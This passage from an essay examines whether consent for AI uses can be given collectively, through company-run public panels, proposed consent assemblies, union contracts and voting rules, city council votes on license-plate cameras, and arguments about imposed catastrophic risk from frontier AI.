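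The Foundation has said that it won't bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors. Editors of the English Wikipedia have meanwhile made their own rules about AI. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to immediately delete some articles that were evidently written by AI and that no person had checked. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. These rules bind all editors, including those who disagree, and are within the community's usual authority over article content.

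### Panels that companies run

Several AI companies have invited groups of ordinary people to advise them. The members usually learn more about the question than voters would, and the company can choose them to resemble the wider public.

| Panel | Sample | Method | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Briefing material, small online discussions, questions to experts, surveys before and after | Published the results and said they would inform its work |
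| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Writing principles for a chatbot and voting on each other's | Trained an experimental model on the result and later added one principle to Claude's rules |
| OpenAI's Collective Alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranking a chatbot's answers to contested questions | Changed parts of its rules for model behavior and postponed or declined other changes |

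Meta ran its forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Most participants thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people know about it. Meta published the results in April 2024. Two months later, it told Europeans that it would train AI on their posts, which it apparently hadn't asked the forum about. A company that chooses what a panel discusses can sincerely consult people about one matter and still decide a more sensitive one alone.

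Anthropic's experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had the clearest link between what people said and what a model did. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the company's own list. The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as the other and showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group.

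Anthropic nevertheless kept its own list for Claude, the product people use. In 2024 it added one principle from the public's list, on respecting the needs of people with disabilities. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document written by its own staff. The participants had no way to object, because they had given advice that Anthropic had never promised to follow.

OpenAI compared its participants' rankings with the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found that the two mostly agreed, and it used the disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI's staff then chose among these proposals. That may have produced better rules, since some popular ideas are dangerous and a panel may not have heard the reasons against them. But it means the company made the decisions after consulting the panel.

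### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues would give panels much more power. Their proposed "consent assembly" would decide whether companies may use people's data for a particular purpose, and its decision would become the default for everyone in a country. They adapt the method from citizens' assemblies, such as those Ireland has held on abortion and same-sex marriage.

A regulator or company would first describe the use it wants permission for. Organizers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then hold a lottery among those who accept to select 30 to 200 members with a suitable mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics. The members would hear from companies, lawyers, engineers and privacy groups, and then deliberate with a neutral facilitator. They could consent, refuse, or consent on conditions, such as a time limit on keeping the data. If the technology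 or the law changed, a new assembly with different members would reconsider the decision.

Kyi and colleagues recommend selecting panel members partly by their attitudes to privacy. This matters if people who care strongly about privacy are more likely to volunteer. Suppose they make up 20 percent of the population, and 10 percent of them accept the invitation, compared with 4 percent of everyone else. They would then make up about 38 percent of the volunteers, so a lottery that ignored attitudes to privacy would tend to give them a share of seats nearly twice their share of the population.

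The paper illustrates the process with two invented cases. In one, a national regulator asks whether websites may collect data on how people use them to improve their design. The assembly consents on behalf of everyone, but excludes experiments on users and worries about companies using the data to build addictive features. In the other, a start-up wants to train an image generator on pictures people uploaded to several platforms years ago. Because the pictures also show people who never had an account, the assembly includes both users and non-users. A separate assembly consists of women and racialized people. The general assembly refuses, mainly because users couldn't have foreseen this use when they accepted the platforms' terms.

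This is speculative design, a method of imagining how a future institution could work. No real assembly made either decision, so the cases don't show that people would refuse AI training or accept data collection for better websites. One outside expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed the scenarios for realism. The evidence that ordinary people deliberate well and can resist manipulation comes from assemblies on public policy, which mostly advised governments accountable to voters.

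Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose some individual choice, that the system would take a lot of time to introduce, and that companies might try to influence assembly members. They suggest letting individuals opt out, holding some assemblies online (perhaps with an AI moderator), and having a regulator or privacy group run the assemblies. They also concede that one decision for a whole population may not be specific enough to count as consent under the GDPR. An assembly might instead recommend default settings that each person could change, or legislators might add its decisions to the law's list of grounds for using data.

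The legal difficulty reflects a philosophical one. If an assembly of 100 people decided for Meta's 274 million users in the EU, each user would have at most about a one in 2.7 million chance of taking part. On Simmons's view, the assembly has no more authority over the rest than any other 100 strangers. It does better on Stone and Mittelstadt's test of equal influence, since a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat. But an equal chance of influence isn't the same as influence, and citizens can't vote out an assembly that has disbanded, as they can a legislature. A law passed by an elected parliament would give the assembly better authority than the lottery alone.

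The details of the decision rule matter as much as they did at Facebook. The paper suggests passing on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support. If 70 percent of a population would consent after careful thought, a random assembly of 100 would reach that threshold only about 16 percent of the time. If it fell short, the existing default would presumably stay in place. A divided assembly would then leave companies free to continue in a country where they may train unless people object, but would stop them in a country that requires opt-in.

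Kyi and colleagues hope that regulators would enforce an assembly's decisions, but they also expect that companies and regulators could depart from a recommendation if they explained why, and perhaps convene another assembly. Without a limit on repeat assemblies, a company could keep convening them until one gave the answer it wanted. If each assembly had a 20 percent chance of saying yes, at least one of five assemblies would do so about two-thirds of the time.

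The right to opt out would protect a dissenter better in the website case than in the image generator case. A website can stop recording how one visitor uses it. But if the assembly had approved training the image generator, a dissenter could have withdrawn only the pictures she had uploaded, not those her friends had posted of her.

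## When representatives fail the people they speak for

Collective authorization is meant to let a majority, a works council or a randomly chosen assembly agree on behalf of people who would have said no. Representation fails when the body that agrees for a group doesn't answer to its members, or to some of them. This can happen because few members take part, because the majority sacrifices a minority, because the other party controls the representative, or because members gave their authority long ago and nobody has asked them since. A body can also serve its own members well but harm people outside the group, who can't hold it to account.

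### Turnout among the actors

The vote on SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, which includes rules on digital replicas and synthetic performers, shows how few people can decide for a large group. The contract won 91.42 percent of the votes, but TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts turnout at 19.25 percent. Only about 17.6 percent of eligible voters therefore voted yes, and 1.7 percent voted no. Under the union's rules, a contract needs only a majority of the ballots cast, according to the trade site Above the Line.

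Figures for earlier contracts come from Stand-In Central's *The Tentative 2017 Theatrical Agreement Ratified by a Majority of SAG-AFTRA Members* (2017), a 2020 letter from SAG-AFTRA to its members, and the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023).

| Year | Turnout | Yes, among voters | Yes, among all eligible | No, among all eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
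| 2017 | 15.3% | 75.8% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27.2% | 74.2% | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| 2023 | 38.2% | 78.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 2026 | 19.3% | 91.4% | 17.6% | 1.7% |

Perhaps most members were content in 2026. Dalton calls the negotiations "drama-free" and says ratification was widely expected, so a member who liked the deal had little reason to vote. Turnout was highest in 2023, after a 118-day strike. Even with full participation, the 2026 contract would have lost only if about 60 percent of the nonvoters had opposed it, compared with 9 percent of the voters.

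But low turnout doesn't always mean that members are content. In 2017 turnout was even lower, although opponents campaigned for a no vote and won nearly a quarter of the ballots. Stand-In Central calculated that yes votes from 5,197 members, or 3.7 percent, would have been enough to bind everyone. According to Bleeding Cool, the union's president, Sean Astin, hoped for "full participation" in 2026, so he evidently didn't see staying away as a way to agree. An actor who rarely gets work, or who thinks the leaders have already settled everything, may be dissatisfied and still not vote.

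Contentment probably explains more of the 2026 result, since opponents could vote as easily as supporters and hardly any did. Members' opinion of the AI terms is harder to judge because, as at Hyundai, they had to vote on the whole agreement at once, including a merger of two pension plans and higher payments from streaming.

### Authority that nobody renews

*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some dissenters argued a four-year term, instead of the usual three, was a mistake when AI is changing so quickly. They had good reason to doubt that anyone could write AI terms for 2030, since ChatGPT didn't exist four years before the actors voted. The union can't call a strike over synthetic performers until 2030, though it can bargain over them before then. Ray reports that the union's new television animation contracts also run until June 2030. According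 to RedShark News (2026), critics think the test of "significant additional value" is too vague to hold up.

SAG-AFTRA says the studios proposed the longer term for stability, and that it agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile. The longer term also protects actors, because the studios can't demand weaker AI rules before it ends. A three-year contract would have restored the union's right to strike only one year earlier. A clause reopening just the AI terms after two years would have answered the objection better, but the studios, which wanted to avoid another strike like the one in 2023, would presumably have demanded large concessions in return.

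A union's authority to negotiate usually doesn't expire when its contract does. James Sherk of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated in 2016 that 94 percent of the private-sector workers whom American unions represented had never voted for their union. Most had been hired after the election. Workers can force a vote on removing the union if 30 percent of them sign a petition. But while a contract is in force, they can generally file the petition only during one month near the end of the contract, or near the end of its third year if it runs longer than three years.

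The fact that workers haven't removed a union is weak evidence that they support it, for much the same reason that Hume's passenger doesn't consent by staying on the ship. But federal law requires local unions to elect their officers at least every three years, so members who never chose the union can still replace the people who run it. This makes the union more like a government under an old constitution than one that has stopped holding elections. Workers who aren't members can't vote for the officers.

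### A union that bargained against Black workers

In low-turnout votes and old elections, it is often unclear whether the representative has harmed anyone. But in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944), a union had made an agreement with the railroad in order to harm a minority of the workers it represented. Bester Steele was a Black fireman, a worker who tended the boiler of a steam locomotive. Most of the railroad's firemen were white and had chosen the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen as their union, so it represented every fireman there, including Steele, even though it didn't admit Black members.

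According to Steele's complaint, the union told 21 railroads in 1940 that it wanted to change their contract to eventually exclude all Black firemen. It didn't inform the Black firemen. The resulting agreement limited them to half of the jobs in each class of service in a district, and gave every new run and vacancy to white men until the railroad reached that limit. Steele was one of five Black firemen who, along with one white fireman, held some of the best jobs. The railroad and the union declared these jobs vacant and gave them to four white union members, all with less seniority than Steele. He was out of work for 16 days and then got harder work with longer hours and lower pay.

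Alabama's highest court held that the union had no legal duty to protect the minority. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Black firemen could neither join the union nor choose another, so the union's authority over them came "not from their action or consent" but from a statute. The statute gave the union powers like those of a legislature, along with a duty to represent everyone fairly and "without hostile discrimination". American lawyers call this the duty of fair representation. It requires a union to consider the views of workers who aren't members and, where necessary, to give them notice and a hearing before it acts.

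The decision fits the distinction between collective authorization and individual consent. The Court did not treat Steele as having agreed to anything through his representative, and the union owed him protection because he hadn't. But the protection was limited, since the union could still refuse Black members, leaving them no vote on what it negotiated. It could also sign contracts that hurt some workers if the differences were based on relevant matters such as seniority, skill or the type of work. The warehouse union could therefore probably accept a pace target that favors fast workers, unless it did so to drive out a particular group.

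### What a worker has to prove

Most workers who feel let down by a union can't point to anything as blatant as the firemen's contract. In 1960, Swift & Company dismissed Benjamin Owens, who had high blood pressure, from its Kansas City meatpacking plant, citing poor health, although two outside doctors had cleared him for work. His union took his grievance through four of the five steps in the contract and paid for another medical examination. When the result went against him, the union declined to take the case to arbitration, the fifth step. Owens sued the union's officers, and a jury awarded him just over $10,000.

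In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), decided after Owens's death, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a union breaches its duty only when its conduct toward a worker is "arbitrary, discriminatory, or in bad faith". Proving that Owens had been fit for work wasn't enough, because the union could have been honestly mistaken. In 1991 the Court applied the same test to contract negotiations and added that a union acts arbitrarily only if its behavior is so unreasonable as to be irrational.

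Suppose the warehouse software flags a worker as idle while she is helping a colleague who has fainted, and the employer fires her. The union reads the scanner log, decides it can't win, and drops her case. To win in court, she would have to show both that the dismissal broke the contract and that the union had been irrational, dishonest or hostile. She would normally have six months to sue, and she might need most of that time to find out how the software defines idleness.

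A union takes a greater legal risk if it doesn't investigate at all. FindLaw summarizes *Hines v. Anchor Motor Freight*, in which drivers accused of dishonesty alleged that minimal investigation would have cleared them and that their union had made no effort to investigate. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed such workers to sue their employer even though an arbitration committee had ruled against them. By analogy, a union that accepts a discipline flag without asking how the software produced it is at greater risk than one that asks and then gives up.

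The Court had a practical reason for making a breach hard to prove. According to testimony in *Vaca*, only one of 967 grievances at Swift's plants had gone to arbitration in about two years. If each arbitration had cost the union $5,000, pursuing them all would have cost $4.8 million. As a result of this leniency, the duty protects workers much better against a hostile union than a careless one. That may be one reason the workers in *Fernandez v. Kerry* never accused their union of representing them unfairly.

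### Paying for an unwanted representative

Some workers don't want a union to represent them, however fair it is. They can object on grounds of freedom of association that a right to join with others means little without a right to refuse. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, had to pay about $45 a month to AFSCME, a public employees' union he hadn't joined and whose bargaining positions he opposed. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that governments can't force employees to pay such fees. The ruling rested on free speech, but the majority also described exclusive representation as "a significant impingement on associational freedoms".

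Unions reply that workers who don't pay are free riders. Suppose it costs $40,000 a year to represent the 100 warehouse workers, or $400 each, and the contract is worth $1,000 to each of them. Everyone gains from having the union, but each worker gains more if the others pay. If 60 stop paying, the remaining 40 have to pay $1,000 each and gain nothing. The union can't leave the other 60 out of the contract because it has a duty of fair representation.

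This is a good reason to charge a worker who likes the contract and would rather not pay, but it doesn't justify charging a worker whom the contract makes worse off. In *Janus*, the majority compared such a worker to someone "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage", an image very close to Hume's. Like an employer that compensates holdouts, the union can't easily tell which objectors are sincere.

Under *Janus*, a public employee who dislikes her union's agreement on AI can stop paying the union, but the agreement still binds her. If she also gives up her membership, she usually loses her vote on the next agreement. The ruling doesn't cover private employers such as the warehouse. About half the states ban compulsory union fees at private employers, and the rest allow them.

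### People outside the group, and representatives the employer controls

The duty of fair representation protects people in the bargaining unit, but the unit's contract may put other people out of work. *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Howard* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Black "train porters" whom a white brakemen's union didn't represent. The union had forced the porters' railroad to accept a contract that would help union members take over the porters' jobs. The Court held that a union can't use its legal power to take jobs from Black workers and give them to white workers, even if the Black workers belong to another unit.

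That rule covers outsiders, but it is directed at racial discrimination. If the warehouse union accepts an AI schedule on condition that the employer cuts temporary agency workers first, the agency workers would probably have no claim against the union, because its motive is to protect its own members. The union may not even have behaved badly, since its members elected it to look after them. But its agreement can't give the employer any authority over the agency workers, who need their own representative or a law that protects them.

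Employers can also control the body that is supposed to bargain with them. *Section 2 Source of the Duty* (2000) describes *Wallace Corp. v. NLRB*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Steele*. An "independent" union won an election at the company against a rival from the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a national federation. The winning union and the company then agreed that only its members could work there, an arrangement called a closed shop. The labor board found that the company had set up and used this union to keep the rival out, and knew it would refuse to admit the rival's supporters. The Court upheld an order to reinstate 43 workers who had lost their jobs.

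The workers at Wallace had voted in an election, so an election alone doesn't rule out capture. An employer can also capture representatives with favors instead of a puppet union. Volkswagen secretly paid the chair of its works council nearly €2 million in bonuses over about ten years, and German courts later convicted both him and the personnel director who had approved the money. In negotiations over AI, an employer may not need to bribe anyone, because representatives who learn about the system only from the vendor's demonstrations may accept the vendor's claims when they have no way to check them.

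### When a group should withhold consent

Legal rules like the duty of fair representation deal with a representative's motives. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look instead at what members want, and ask when a group should count as having consented to an option. In their model, each person ranks the options and says which ones she accepts. The group decides only which options are permissible, and someone else chooses among them later. In the warehouse, the workers would decide which versions of the system the employer may install.

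Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option.

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option exists.

A majority threshold deals with the first reason by excluding anything that fewer than half the workers accept. For the second, they propose the disapproval veto core, which lets a group block options in proportion to its size. Let *n* be the number of voters and *s* the size of the group. The group blocks an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options that they all rank higher is greater than

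1 − *s*/*n*.

Suppose the employer offers ten versions of the warehouse system. A group of 40 workers with the same ranking can block a version they disapprove of if they prefer more than 60 percent of the versions to it. That means at least seven of the ten, so they can block their three worst. A group of 20 must prefer more than 80 percent, or at least nine, so it can block only its worst. A group of 10 can't block anything, because it must prefer more than 90 percent, and the nine versions it prefers to its worst are exactly 90 percent.

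The paper also proposes a stronger rule, the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the total number of people. The table assumes that all the other workers accept the versions in question.

| Workers who disapprove | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Block none | Block their 3 worst | Block their 6 worst |
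| 20 | Block none | Block their worst | Block their 2 worst |
| 10 | Block none | Block none | Block their worst |
| 7 | Block none | Block none | Block none |

The choice of rule matters most when a workforce is divided. Suppose the share of a worker's pay that depends on her speed falls with each version, from version 1 to version 10. Sixty fast workers prefer lower-numbered versions and accept 1 to 6. Forty slower workers rank the versions in the opposite order and accept 7 to 10.

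Under the majority threshold, the employer may install any of versions 1 to 6, including the one the slower workers fear most. Under the disapproval veto core, the slower workers block 1 to 3 and the fast ones block 7 to 10, which leaves the compromises, 4 to 6. The approval-weighted rule permits nothing, because the slower workers can block all six versions the majority accepts. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1981 that a veto proportional to a group's size is the strongest that groups can have if at least one option must always remain.

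The disapproval veto core also has a serious weakness, since it can permit a version that nobody accepts. Suppose every worker accepts only her favorite and ranks version 5 second, and the favorites are spread evenly over the other nine versions. Everyone disapproves of version 5, but no large group agrees on a better version, so no group can block it. The approval-weighted rule avoids this because at least half the workers accept any version it permits.

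The third reason for exclusion applies most clearly when everyone accepts some option. It then excludes any option that even one person disapproves of. If all 100 workers can accept a fixed pace target, the employer may not choose an average-based target that 93 of them accept. This seems fair, but the result depends heavily on which options are listed. If "no system" is listed and every worker could accept it, a single objection excludes any version of the system, and the problems of requiring unanimity return.

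### How often the rules go wrong

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The other four contained surveys from nine political elections, 60 cases based on people's priorities for allocating kidneys, 60 based on dilemmas about self-driving cars, and 600 artificial votes.

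| Test | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers: permitted something most people rejected | 0 of 319 | 52 of 319 | 0 of 319 |
| AI answers: permitted something a minority should have been able to block | 50 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 0 of 319 |
| Kidneys: permitted something most people rejected | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Kidneys: permitted something a minority should have been able to block | 37 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

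In political elections, the disapproval veto core typically let through a candidate whom only about 4 percent of voters accepted. The majority threshold never failed the minority test in those elections or in the self-driving cases, so how badly minorities fare under it depends on how people's opinions are distributed. In 175 of the 319 cases about AI answers, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. All three rules in the table often permitted worse answers as well, because none of them accounts for the third reason.

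The zeros follow from how the researchers defined the rules, but the experiments also show that simpler rules often fail on realistic preferences, not only in contrived examples. None of the data came from a workplace, though, and the researchers had to infer what people would accept in the kidney and self-driving cases. They also assumed that everyone answers truthfully, which is doubtful when workers are bargaining over their own pay.

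### Minority vetoes

A proportional veto would have helped the 40 slower workers, but it does nothing for the seven objectors unless the list has at least 15 versions. The list is also easy to manipulate. If the employer adds five absurd versions that everyone hates, the 40 slower workers can block only their five worst out of 15, which are the absurd ones. The three versions they would otherwise have blocked become permissible again. So someone other than the employer has to control the list, perhaps an independent chair like the one on a German conciliation committee.

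Workers can manipulate the veto too. A slower worker who could live with version 3 has a reason to say she can't, because that helps her group block it. This is the holdout problem on a smaller scale, with a group of 40 rather than one person exaggerating. Each block may also send the employer back to its vendor. If workers blocked a quarter of the 48 changes the employer makes each year, and each block took a month to resolve, an average of one change would be waiting at any time. That delay seems tolerable for rules on pay and discipline, but not for a repair that prevents injuries.

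### Seats for outsiders

Another repair is to give seats to people whom the agreement affects but the body doesn't represent. Suppose the permanent workers' five representatives favor the AI schedule by three votes to two, and the body gains two seats for agency workers, who both vote no. The schedule now loses by four votes to three, although most of the permanent workers' representatives wanted it. The larger body may also take longer to agree, and the permanent workers may trust it less.

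It would be better to give the outsiders a decisive say only on the terms that concern them, such as who loses shifts first. But somebody still has to choose who speaks for them. Agency workers can elect a representative, but people grouped together only by a vendor's model can't. A representative chosen by the employer might be worse than none, because the employer could then claim that the outsiders had agreed.

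### Expiry dates

The most direct remedy for authority granted long ago is permission that expires unless members renew it, but this makes the employer's savings less certain. Suppose the schedule saves the employer $50,000 a year, or $200,000 over four years. If the workers vote at the end of each year and are 90 percent likely to renew, the expected savings fall to about $172,000. The employer will therefore invest less in the system and offer the workers less in return for their agreement.

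Expiry dates can also be used to weaken unions. Wisconsin's Act 10, passed in 2011, required most public employees' unions to win a new election every year with the votes of 51 percent of all the workers they represented. A worker who didn't vote in effect voted against the union. By that standard, none of the four SAG-AFTRA contracts in the table would have passed. Letting individual permissions for AI expire is fairer than making the union win an election every year, because workers can then refuse a system without losing their representative.

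### Individual exit

For a separable use, the simplest fix is to let each worker opt out. The seven objectors can refuse pace recording without finding allies, controlling the list or waiting for the next vote, and the other 93 keep the system. Opting out protects the objectors whether the union is captured, careless or just siding with the majority. But it doesn't help with the shift schedule or prevent data spillover.

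When objectors leave and lose their votes, they can also weaken the objectors who stay. Suppose 25 of the 40 slower workers leave the union in protest. Under the disapproval veto core, the remaining 15 out of 75 can block only the one version they like least, while all 40 could have blocked three. A worker who opts out of pace recording should therefore keep her vote on the rest of the system, including the shifts she still has to work.

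## AI that affects the public at large

The warehouse workers can elect people to bargain for them and can ask their employer to leave them out of some uses of AI, but a driver who passes a police camera has neither option. The camera photographs every car, software reads the license plate, and the police can later look up where the car has been. An opt-out would make the system useless because car thieves would use it.

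Pedestrians are in a similar position with driverless cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's passengers could decide whether to trust its software, but she had no such choice. The most capable AI systems may expose far more people to risks they didn't choose, including people who have never used a computer.

### The argument from imposed risk

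Critics of advanced AI often rely on an argument with four steps.

1. Imposing a serious risk on people requires their consent.
2. Developing advanced AI imposes a serious risk on everyone.
3. Not everyone has consented.
4. So developing advanced AI is wrongful.

Step 3 is plainly true. Step 2 is disputed, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations described the risks as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Someone who thinks the chance is negligible can reject the argument at step 2. But many people who accept step 2 still think development can be legitimate, so they must reject step 1.

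Ordinary driving seems to be a counterexample to step 1. Traffic crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or one resident in 8,500. Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept this risk, yet few people think a careful driver wrongs everyone she passes.

A defender of step 1 can reply that no single driver imposes a serious risk on any one person, because the deaths are spread over roughly 240 million drivers. By contrast, if one company's AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, that company alone would expose each American to as much risk as 85 years of traffic.

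This reply deals with driving but not with a dam that has a small chance of bursting and drowning a town. A single authority builds the dam and the risk to the town is serious, but most people think the authority may build it after a fair public decision, with good safety measures, even if some residents object. As with O'Neill's uniform measures, if each resident had a veto, almost nobody could build dams.

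### Fair exchanges of risk

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a condition that can explain both examples. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but holds that other considerations can override it. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive or light a stove. In his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two neighbors who drive endanger each other, but both get to travel. A neighbor who never drives still benefits from deliveries and ambulances.

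Because the condition covers each person, it is stricter than comparing total benefits with total risks, a method Hansson (2000) rejects in *Seven Myths of Risk*. US legislators considered the looser test for AI in the July draft of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which counted safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Sponsors have since revised the bill.

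Suppose an AI system gives ten people a benefit worth $100 each and exposes 90 others to a risk that each would pay $5 to avoid. The gains total $1,000 and the losses $450, so the system passes a test that compares total gains with total losses, but it fails Hansson's test because 90 people are worse off. If the ten paid each of the 90 people $6, they would keep $460 between them and everyone would gain.

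Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, looks more like the first arrangement than the second. A signatory of a 2025 statement on superintelligence says in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". Developers can answer that the benefits will spread. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) mentions faster science and help in finding treatments for diseases. New medicines eventually reach poor countries, but a farmer in Malawi would bear the same risk of extinction as an OpenAI shareholder and probably gain much less.

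So step 1 needs an exception for fair exchanges, and the argument then needs a further premise, that this exchange is unfair. That premise seems plausible now, although companies and governments could make it less plausible by sharing the gains more widely. How large a share would be fair depends on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about. A developer that profits from the answer shouldn't make that judgment alone.

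### New technology as a social experiment

Medicine already has procedures for exposing people to uncertain risks. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel would adapt them to technology, because nobody can reliably predict how a new technology will change society. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and judges it by four principles of research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates the idea by imagining that Steve Jobs had launched a cancer drug instead of the iPhone, in which case regulators would have insisted on years of trials first.

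Van de Poel derives conditions from these principles. Organizers should contain the risks, expand the experiment gradually and be able to stop it. He also asks that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw, though he doesn't require everyone's consent.

San Francisco's driverless taxis met some of these conditions. In August 2023 a state commission voted 3–1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides at all hours, over the objections of city officials. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. Waymo kept operating, and in 2025 its researchers reported that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians over 56.7 million miles than human drivers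 would have had. If that figure is right, pedestrians gain from Waymo's cars, and Hansson's condition is easy to meet even though nobody asked for their consent.

Frontier AI is harder to contain and stop. A company can switch off its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the feared catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to learn from the experiment. People also can't withdraw, because someone who refuses to use AI is still exposed to what other people's AI does.

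Critics can object that every invention, including the bicycle, is an experiment in this sense, and that requiring public approval for all of them would be absurd. Van de Poel's approach is most useful if its requirements increase with the potential harm. A translation app would then need very little approval, while a system that might escape its developer's control would need a great deal.

### What people would agree to

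One alternative to asking everyone is to work out what they would accept if asked. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. No one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people drive carefully, because almost everyone would be worse off without it.

Like Simmons, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The objection matters less if the purpose of imagining agreement is to find out whether a risk is fair. Hansson's own condition doesn't require an actual contract. But imagining agreement gives a clear answer only if reasonable people's interests align.

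Suppose an advanced AI would halve everyone's chance of dying of disease over the next ten years, but has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody. A 75-year-old woman whose chance of dying of disease is 40 percent would see it fall to 20 percent, a reduction far larger than the added risk. A 20-year-old man whose chance is 0.5 percent would see it fall by only 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the added risk. She could reasonably accept the AI and he could reasonably refuse it, and they may also doubt the 1 percent figure. Because reasonable people would disagree in a case like this, someone who appeals to "what people would agree to" tends to mean what they would agree to themselves.

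### Mountain View cancels its license-plate cameras

Elected councils can make such decisions with real votes. Mountain View, California, had been testing license-plate readers from the company Flock Safety. San José Spotlight (2026) reports that the city's police chief, Mike Canfield, disclosed in January 2026 that unauthorized law enforcement agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year. The cameras were turned off on February 2. On February 24, after dozens of residents urged it to act, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. "Public safety must be grounded in community trust," said Mayor Emily Ann Ramos in City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

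The council stopped the cameras for everyone, which no driver could have done by refusing consent. But the case also shows that public authorization alone doesn't prevent misuse. A council that lets its own police search plate data hasn't given other agencies permission to do so, yet the unauthorized searches went on for over a year before the public heard about them. A city that approves such a system therefore also needs someone to check regularly who is using it.

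The dozens of speakers were a small, self-selected part of a city of about 80,000, and people whose stolen cars the police had recovered might have said something different. The councillors' votes carry more weight than the speeches because all residents can vote the councillors out. But the council didn't represent people who only drive through the city, and the cameras recorded many commuters because Google has its headquarters in Mountain View.

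The decision was closer in Bandera, Texas, where the council voted 3–2 in May 2026 to cancel a Flock contract that a previous council had approved, according to Bandera Bulletin's *Council votes to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). The reversal meant that residents didn't have to live with permission that earlier councillors had given, though such a narrow reversal may look unstable.

A council can end a contract without rejecting the technology. Asheville, North Carolina, voted 5–2 to drop Flock and remove its 11 cameras, but Enlace Latino NC reports that the council had also approved, 6–1, a center that will combine video cameras, license-plate readers and technology from another company, Axon. A council can also keep part of a system. City of Lakewood's *Council Recap* (2026) reports that after a trial with 59 plate readers and 10 video cameras, the California city's council considered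 an agreement to continue "certain elements".

### Referendums and citizens' assemblies

A referendum lets voters decide on surveillance separately from everything else a council does, at least if the measure covers only surveillance. In March 2024, 54 percent of San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which let the police try new surveillance technology for a year before the city's legislators had to approve a policy for it. It also loosened the rules on car chases and reduced officers' paperwork. A voter who wanted one of these changes had to accept them all, as union members did at Hyundai.

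Voters in a referendum also have little reason to study the question, since one vote almost never decides it. Ireland addressed this problem when deciding on abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard experts and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then drafted a proposal, which 66 percent of voters approved in May 2018. The assembly's members studied the question without having to claim authority over other citizens, who could vote on the proposal themselves.

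A city could decide about cameras this way, and a country could decide how much risk from AI it will tolerate. Unlike the panels that AI companies run, such an assembly would lead to a decision the companies had to obey. Approving individual models this way would be impractical, because Ireland's process took about a year and a half, and a leading AI company may release several new models in that time. Voters could instead set general limits and leave a regulator to apply them.

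### Proposals for frontier AI

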